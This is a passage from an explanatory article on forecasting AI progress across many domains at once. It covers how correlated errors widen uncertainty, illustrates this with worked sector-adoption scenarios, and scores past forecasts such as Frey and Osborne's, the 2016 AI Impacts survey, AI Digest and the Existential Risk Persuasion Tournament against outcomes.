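| 1 | 20 | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 32 |
| 3 | 60 | 62 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | 70 | 72 |

The scores in the two domains have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise every year, but their forecast errors have a correlation of −1. Whenever bookkeeping beat its forecast, warehouse packing fell short by the same amount, so the sum of the two scores matched the forecast every year. A forecaster who put 0.99 into the formula would wrongly expect the total to vary widely around its forecast.

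Forecasts for two domains can miss in the same direction even when scores in those domains are negatively correlated across models. Suppose two models are released in the same month, and one is better at code while the other is better at images. Scores across the pair would be negatively correlated, but if a chip shortage slowed both developers, AI could still fall short of both the code and image forecasts.

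### Whether AI advances everywhere together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for those from the same category (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor, a hidden ability inferred from scores that rise and fall together, explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the opposite view, that each benchmark measures a separate and uncorrelated ability, as the naive assumption of many leaderboards.

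Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that METR's tests cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them tests of paid or multi-step work, for 96 combinations of model and settings. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

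Even the adjusted figure is a poor estimate of how surprises correlate across domains. A small model scores below a large one of the same age on nearly every test, which raises the correlation but has no bearing on whether next year's best model will beat expectations in every domain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in an earlier set of scores largely reflected model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in those data from 0.64 to 0.48.

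A forecaster also needs to know why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a breakthrough should help on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Domains would then improve together mainly because progress in each depends on the money and computing power available.

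Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. "Claudiness" in the title refers to a second, much weaker pattern in the data, in which Claude models were relatively good at multi-step computer work and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on agentic coding.

Trends within each domain are more useful than a single comparison of models. METR measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares nine benchmarks:

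| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubled about every 20 months |

A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the estimates are noisy and come mostly from domains that suit AI. METR notes that the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from these domains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically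 valuable tasks.

The same number of doublings can also mean different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If two domains are at different points on the scale, their time horizons could double at the same pace while AI improves much faster in one of them.

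The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues covers a far wider range of work. It contrasts "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which performance improves on many tasks at once. Workers rated answers from 41 language models, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. In the July 2026 version of the paper, success rates on tasks that involve text ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair.

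Mertens and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and that the gains were broadly similar across job families, with a few exceptions. Tasks ten times longer had success rates only about 7 percentage points lower. On METR's software tasks, success falls about four times as steeply with task length, measured in log-odds.

This is good evidence that progress in office work is broad. But the study leaves out purely physical tasks, where progress is most likely to diverge, and it measures only a shared trend. Testing whether surprises were also shared would have required forecasting each job family in advance and comparing the errors.

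Rates of improvement can differ even between closely related tasks. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave successive Gemini models puzzles about balanced scales, some described in words and others drawn as pictures. Both versions used the same kind of equations, but the models improved much faster on the verbal one. They made little progress on the tests of visual organisation, which included spotting what was missing from a picture.

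The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the best available test of whether a surprise affects several domains at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On these, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

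The surprise was less widespread than a count of three out of four implies. The capabilities index includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index, and all three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. The WeirdML result is also weak evidence, because only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models.

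A more recent jump in AI hacking ability is harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reports that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the hacking trend. Including Mythos Preview shortened the software doubling time only to 4.0 months, but a single model has little effect on a long trend. Neither test can measure the jump well, because AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

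A forecaster can reasonably assume that surprises in programming, mathematics and hacking are strongly correlated with each other, and somewhat correlated with surprises in other office work. The link to driving, packing or nursing is much less certain. None of these studies provides a value for $r$, so a forecaster should try several.

### Shared errors in ratings and deployment

Raters make similar mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 71 quantitative results about AI progress and found that 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. The audit covered a selected set of AI systems, so the share may differ in the wider literature. Costa warns that results built on the same tasks and methods can have correlated errors. If METR's tasks were easier than real work, a rater who used them to judge eight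 sectors could be too optimistic about all eight.

Suppose each of eight ratings is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The expected count is then typically wrong by $0.1 \times \sqrt{8} = 0.28$ if the errors are independent, and by 0.8 if they are all in the same direction.

Forecasts of deployment have further sources of shared error. If a developer limits access to its best model, or a government delays the release, every sector that planned to use it has to wait. A rise in the price of computing power makes AI less attractive to both law firms and warehouses. A court ruling that makes companies liable for their AI's mistakes could slow adoption in medicine, finance and law at the same time.

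Other obstacles affect only some sectors. A rule that a doctor must sign every prescription constrains hospitals and pharmacies but not advertising agencies, so it belongs in the ratings for the affected sectors rather than in the common factor.

The five-domain example applied the 40% chance of adoption independently to each domain. If the 40% is instead the chance of a single event that affects every domain, such as a change in liability law, the expected number of domains is still 1.3. But the chance of adoption in at least one domain falls from 78% to 40%, and the chance of adoption in all five rises from less than 0.1% to 3%.

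### Eight sectors in three worlds

Suppose a forecaster wants to know in how many of eight sectors more than half of firms will use AI every working day by the end of 2028. The ratings are illustrative:

| Sectors | Probability for each |
|---|---|
| Software, customer support | 95% |
| Accounting, advertising | 80% |
| Law, insurance | 50% |
| Construction, home care | 15% |

The expected count is $2 \times (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.15) = 4.8$. If the sectors are independent, the variance is

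$$2 \times (0.0475 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.1275) = 1.17$$

and the standard deviation is 1.08. All eight sectors reach the threshold with probability $0.95^2 \times 0.80^2 \times 0.50^2 \times 0.15^2 = 0.3\%$. To find the chance of exactly seven, the forecaster takes each sector in turn as the only failure and adds up the eight results, which gives 4.5%. The chance of seven or more is therefore 4.9% before rounding.

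To allow for correlation, the forecaster imagines three versions of the next few years. In the slow world, investment falls and new laws hold back adoption. In the fast world, a new training method works well and prices drop. The middle world is close to what most people expect. The forecaster re-rates every sector in each world so that the weighted average still equals the original rating. For example, the average for law and insurance is $\tfrac14 \times 20\% + \tfrac12 \times 50\% + \tfrac14 \times 80\% = 50\%$.

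| | Slow | Middle | Fast | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | |
| Software, customer support | 88% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Accounting, advertising | 60% | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Law, insurance | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Construction, home care | 2% | 12% | 34% | 15% |
| Expected count | 3.40 | 4.86 | 6.08 | 4.80 |
| Variance of the count | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
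| Chance of seven or more | 0.05% | 4.3% | 33.6% | 10.6% |

Within each world the sectors are independent, so the forecaster can use the simple formulas there. The average variance within the worlds and the variance between their expected counts then add up, as they did for the economists' growth forecasts:

$$1.02 + \left[\tfrac14(3.40-4.80)^2 + \tfrac12(4.86-4.80)^2 + \tfrac14(6.08-4.80)^2\right] = 1.02 + 0.90 = 1.92$$

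The standard deviation rises from 1.08 to 1.39, and the chance of seven or more sectors rises from 4.9% to 10.6%. Nearly four fifths of that 10.6% comes from the fast world. The chance of three sectors or fewer also rises, from 11% to 18%.

The correlations between sectors are modest. Across the three worlds, the results for law and insurance correlate at 0.18, and those for software and customer support at only 0.04. Together, the correlations among all 28 pairs of sectors still double the chance of an extreme result.

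### Trying other assumptions

The three worlds are guesses, so the forecaster should repeat the calculation with different ones. The next table keeps all eight ratings the same and changes only how the sectors are connected.

| Assumption | Standard deviation | Seven or more | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sectors | 1.08 | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Two groups of four, each with its own three worlds | 1.21 | 7.3% | 0.7% |
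| Hidden factor, $r = 0.2$ | 1.37 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Three worlds | 1.39 | 10.6% | 1.6% |
| Hidden factor, $r = 0.5$ | 1.70 | 16% | 4.7% |
| Strict ladder | 2.14 | 15% | 15% |

The second row splits each pair of sectors between the two groups, so software could have a fast world while customer support has a slow one. If progress in robotics is only weakly correlated with progress in language models, separate groups for physical and office work would be more realistic than one set of worlds for all sectors.

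In the strict ladder, the two sectors in each pair always succeed or fail together, so the count can only be even. This makes "seven or more" exactly as likely as "all eight", and slightly less likely than it is with $r = 0.5$.

Changing the chances of the worlds can change each sector's overall probability as well as the correlation between sectors. If the slow world has a 40% chance, the middle one 50% and the fast one 10%, every sector's overall probability falls, so the expected count drops to 4.4 and the chance of seven or more drops to 5.5%. To test only the correlation, a forecaster has to adjust the probabilities within the worlds until each sector's average is back at its original rating.

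With more sectors or unequal weights, simulation is easier than exact calculation. It works as in the election forecasts, except that each run draws one of the three worlds instead of a national shift.

Past forecasts can eventually show which assumption is best. Over repeated rounds with similar ratings, the squared gap between the expected and actual counts should average about 1.17 if the sectors are independent and about 1.92 if the three-worlds assumption is right. Because one unusual year can shift the average a lot, it would take roughly 20 rounds to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. A forecaster who does one round a year will need to rely on judgement for a long time, so the 10.6% should appear next to the table's range of 4.9% to 16%, with the assumption behind each figure.

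## How forecasts built from parts have compared with outcomes

Errors in forecasts for individual domains can cancel out and leave the overall forecast correct, or they can all be in the same direction and make it badly wrong. A forecaster therefore needs to score the domain forecasts and the overall forecast separately, then work out how much of the error the domains shared.

### Scoring the domains, the total and the shift

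The forecaster calculates the Brier score across the domains and compares the expected total number of passes with the actual number. The forecaster then finds the single shift on the logit scale that, applied to every domain, would have made those two numbers equal, and recalculates the Brier score with that shift. If the score improves a lot, most of the error was shared, and if it hardly changes, the errors ran in different directions.

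Here are two possible results for the five-domain example, where the expected number of passes was 3.2.

| Domains that pass | Brier score | Shift needed | Brier score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, contract drafting, warehouse packing | 0.18 | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| Bookkeeping only | 0.30 | −2.4 | 0.08 |

In the first case the forecaster overestimated video editing and underestimated warehouse packing, and no single shift can correct both errors. In the second, one shift removes almost three quarters of the score. The second result could also be bad luck, since five independent domains with these ratings would produce at most one pass about 4% of the time. If every domain passes, or every domain fails, no finite shift is large enough, so the forecaster knows the direction of the error but not its size.

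Forecasts of numbers, such as test scores, split more neatly. If $e_i$ is the result minus the forecast in domain $i$, and $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - \bar e)^2$$

The first term on the right is the part that one common correction would have removed, and the second is scatter. Even when errors are independent, the first term is on average $1/n$ of the total, because the errors rarely cancel exactly.

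Each date provides many domain results but only one total and one shift. A forecaster who rates 50 domains a year has 200 results after four years, enough for a rough check of what each label means, but only four shifts for estimating how large shared errors tend to be. If the shifts follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation from $k$ dates is typically off by a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2(k-1)}$, which is 41% after four dates and 16% after twenty. Scoring every three months instead of every year helps less than it seems to, because a surprise in March usually still affects the results in June.

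### Occupations at high risk

The best-known combined estimate in this field is Frey and Osborne's, which put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. We can't test it as a forecast of jobs lost, because it has no deadline and doesn't define a lost job. But we can check whether the occupations with high risk scores did worse than the others.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the scores with changes in employment and wages between 2019 and 2024.

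| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Occupations that shrank | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 | +26% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.70) | 18 | −6% | 11 | +21% |
| Low (below 0.30) | 16 | +8% | 8 | +22% |

The scores ordered the occupations somewhat better than chance. Across all pairings of a high-risk and a low-risk occupation in the published tables, the high-risk one had the worse change in employment 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores did not help separate high-risk from moderate-risk occupations. The average change in employment for the high-risk group also depends on one outlier, fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the average would be about −6%, the same as for the moderate-risk group.

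The scores were much worse at predicting total job losses than at ranking occupations. Even if every high-risk occupation had shrunk by exactly 3% and every low-risk one had grown by 8%, so that the scores separated the two groups perfectly, 47% would have been far too high as a forecast of jobs lost.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Broady and colleagues took simple averages, so a small occupation such as dredge operators counts as much as a large one such as customer service representatives. The 70 occupations come from a list of jobs where Microsoft's Copilot assistant was most or least applicable, which leaves out the jobs in between. The period includes the pandemic, which cut employment in many of these jobs for reasons unrelated to automation. It also starts six years after Frey and Osborne first published their scores, because official occupation codes changed after 2018.

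Employment grew by 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most applicable and shrank by 1% in those where it was least applicable, the opposite of the pattern expected if AI simply caused job losses. Wages rose by more than a fifth in both groups.

### Employment in AI-exposed occupations

Studies that use newer exposure scores mostly find small effects on overall employment. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. It also cites a Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers and found that tasks had changed but employment, hours and earnings had not. In US Census data, only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, and as many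 report gains as losses.

Young workers are the main exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found, in records from the payroll company ADP, a marked fall in employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, especially software developers and customer service representatives. Employment of older workers in those two occupations held steady or grew. According to SIEPR, other researchers have since found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

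These findings can all be true. If young workers hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 15%, total employment falls by only 1.5%, which an ordinary recovery could hide. Brookings, an American research institute, points out that one of the studies that found no harm relied on a public survey with too few respondents to examine narrow age groups at each level of exposure.

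The cause of the fall in hiring is harder to establish. Two studies found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT appeared that November. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other explanations, the fall among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. SIEPR considers it more plausible that AI had an effect from that year on, because the models and their use had advanced a great deal by then.

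Interest rates are an example of a shared source of error. Brookings notes that exposed occupations also tend to differ from others in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home. If any of these factors affected all exposed occupations at once, falling employment in a hundred of them would be closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. A forecaster can reasonably use exposure to guess where hiring of young people will weaken first, but these studies provide no rate for converting exposure into jobs lost.

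### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

Surveys about milestones give dates, which exposure scores do not. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Levermore (2023), of Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers six and a half years later. He looked at forecasts for the first five and a half years because the definition gave laboratories a year to complete a task.

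He estimated that the experts had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones, and judged that it had reached 10, so their total was nearly right. Their Brier score was 0.21.

That score is less impressive than the total. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 would happen, and gave every milestone the same 28%, would have scored 0.22. The experts did know something about the order, as their record at each level of confidence shows:

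| Probability used in scoring | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 |

The scoring did not capture everything the experts knew, because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability for which they had given a date. If they gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six, he counted their forecast for any time in between as 10%.

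The count was right partly because errors in different fields cancelled out. AI progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The experts gave AI an even chance of writing good Python code within ten years and of beating the best human Angry Birds players within four. By February 2023, AI could write good Python code but had not beaten the best Angry Birds players.

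Levermore also tested for a shared error by moving every forecast earlier or later by the same factor.

| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

No shift improved the score, so the experts' forecasts as a group were not clearly too early or too late. Rounding exaggerates the differences, though, because many of their answers were exactly five years, and making these 20% later moves them just past the cut-off. The number of milestones reached is also partly a matter of opinion. Levermore gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and a count of 15 would have made the experts look much too cautious.

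No one appears to have scored the full list since, but at least one long-range answer about mathematics now looks too cautious. The experts gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a contest for university students, within 35 years, but AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after nine years. A shift of zero in the first few years may therefore be a poor guide to later years, at least in this field.

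### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern in 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, began asking its readers to predict the state of AI a year later. The 421 people who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Four of the questions concerned benchmarks with percentage scores:

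| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0 | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35.0 | 62 | 82.0 | +20.0 |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0 | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |
| Average | 29.1 | 62.5 | 69.1 | +6.6 |

The four forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points, but their mean missed by 6.6 because forecasters were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other three. If all four forecasts had been too low, with errors of the same sizes, their mean would also have missed by 10.1 points.

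The common part accounts for 28% of the squared error, using the formula for splitting errors. It would account for about 25% if the four errors were independent, so these results give no reason to suspect a shared error. However, four benchmarks are too few to rule one out.

Forecasters predicted an average rise of 33 points, and the actual rise was 40. About two thirds of those on the survey's leaderboard had an advantage because they answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the best score to 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, which compares AI with human experts on machine-learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

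The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Many respondents who explained their forecasts thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because these would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what AI could do, and their expectations about reporting lowered the forecast.

The same people did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. In proportional terms, the outdated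 figure explains roughly half the miss, and faster growth than expected explains the rest.

The forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual share was about 0.6%. Because they had also greatly underestimated revenue, they weren't consistently too cautious or too bold about AI's effects. They forecast benchmark results accurately but misjudged what people would buy or worry about.

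The survey also included a small forecast of the kind this procedure produces. Respondents rated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk classification for its models in several areas:

| Area | Change | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

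The forecasts implied 1.55 increases across the three areas, and all three happened. If the areas were independent, the forecasts gave that outcome a 12% chance. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth area, persuasion, from its framework, so it could not be scored. The three results may well share a cause, because one company decided all of them and a more cautious approach to classification would raise every level at once.

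The AI Futures Project helped run a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. Results will not be available until the year ends.

### Forecasting panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a comparison across subjects. It brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

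| Measure | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than expected on all four. If the surprises were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of seeing them together. A shared error is far more plausible, since progress in language models raised all four results. In the AI Digest survey, by contrast, the benchmark errors were scattered. The tournament's forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT and looked about three years ahead, while AI Digest's readers looked one year ahead and could see recent trends.

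Superforecasters and specialists were both too optimistic about climate technology. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The tournament's overall accuracy score would not show that both groups underestimated progress in one field and overestimated it in another.

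Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend, and even the medians didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Scoring a trend line alongside judgements about AI domains is still useful, because it shows whether the judgements are more accurate than the trend.

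The tournament also tested whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions gave different estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy gave no way to choose between the long-term forecasts.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has few settled questions so far, and on the clearest of them AI has progressed faster than forecast. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, according to a reader's comment on that article, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four leading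 models before it had each solved one and had solved three different problems between them. The forecast was probably too low, but a score based on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so it is unclear by how much.

METR's time horizon nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed. In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, up from a starting figure of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Experts had expected a rise of 1.9 hours over eight months, but a rise of 1.6 hours occurred within three weeks.

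LEAP's forecasts can't be scored fairly until the remaining questions resolve. A question about whether AI will reach some level by a future date can resolve early only if AI reaches that level, so the first questions to resolve will tend to be the ones where AI was faster than expected.

### Whether such scores are good evidence

Sarma and colleagues argue that the reliability of long-range AI forecasts is still unknown. No forecast of artificial general intelligence has resolved, and people who are well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on vaguer events decades away. Tests also become less useful as scores rise. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, after which the leading models' scores were too close for the test to separate them. Some models may also have been trained on the questions. In one check, GPT-4 correctly filled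 in a missing answer option 57% of the time.

A change to a benchmark can make a correct forecast look wrong. Costa compared seven AI systems that METR had measured on two versions of its time-horizon test. On a logarithmic scale, a step of 1 on the old version matched a step of about 1.2 on the new one. Three doublings on the old version, or growth of 8 times, would therefore appear as growth of about 12 times on the new one, and someone who had correctly forecast three doublings would seem too cautious. With only seven systems, the matching step on the new version could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, and Costa estimates that establishing a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

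These objections are strongest against treating accurate benchmark forecasts as a sign that forecasts of general AI will also be accurate. The AI Futures Project notes that the good benchmark forecasts for 2025 would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to reach human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date. That inference is naive because the survey tested predictions of benchmark scores, not the step from those scores to human-level AI.

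These objections to benchmark scores are much weaker when the scores are used only to check forecasts of the scores themselves. If a question names the version of a test and the rules for running it, the result shows whether people could predict that number, even if the test is a poor measure of ability. Revenue and official employment figures don't depend on benchmarks. The revenue miss is too large for any plausible revision to remove, and leaked test questions can't explain it.

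Sarma and colleagues put more trust in trends in computing power and investment, and in the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, than in any particular predicted year. They also recommend tracking several capabilities separately instead of one threshold. This would give forecasters more results to learn from on each date, but they would still have one shared shift.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is purely about overall AI capability and depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he has not, their Brier scores on that question will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference far too small to establish which group understood AI better.
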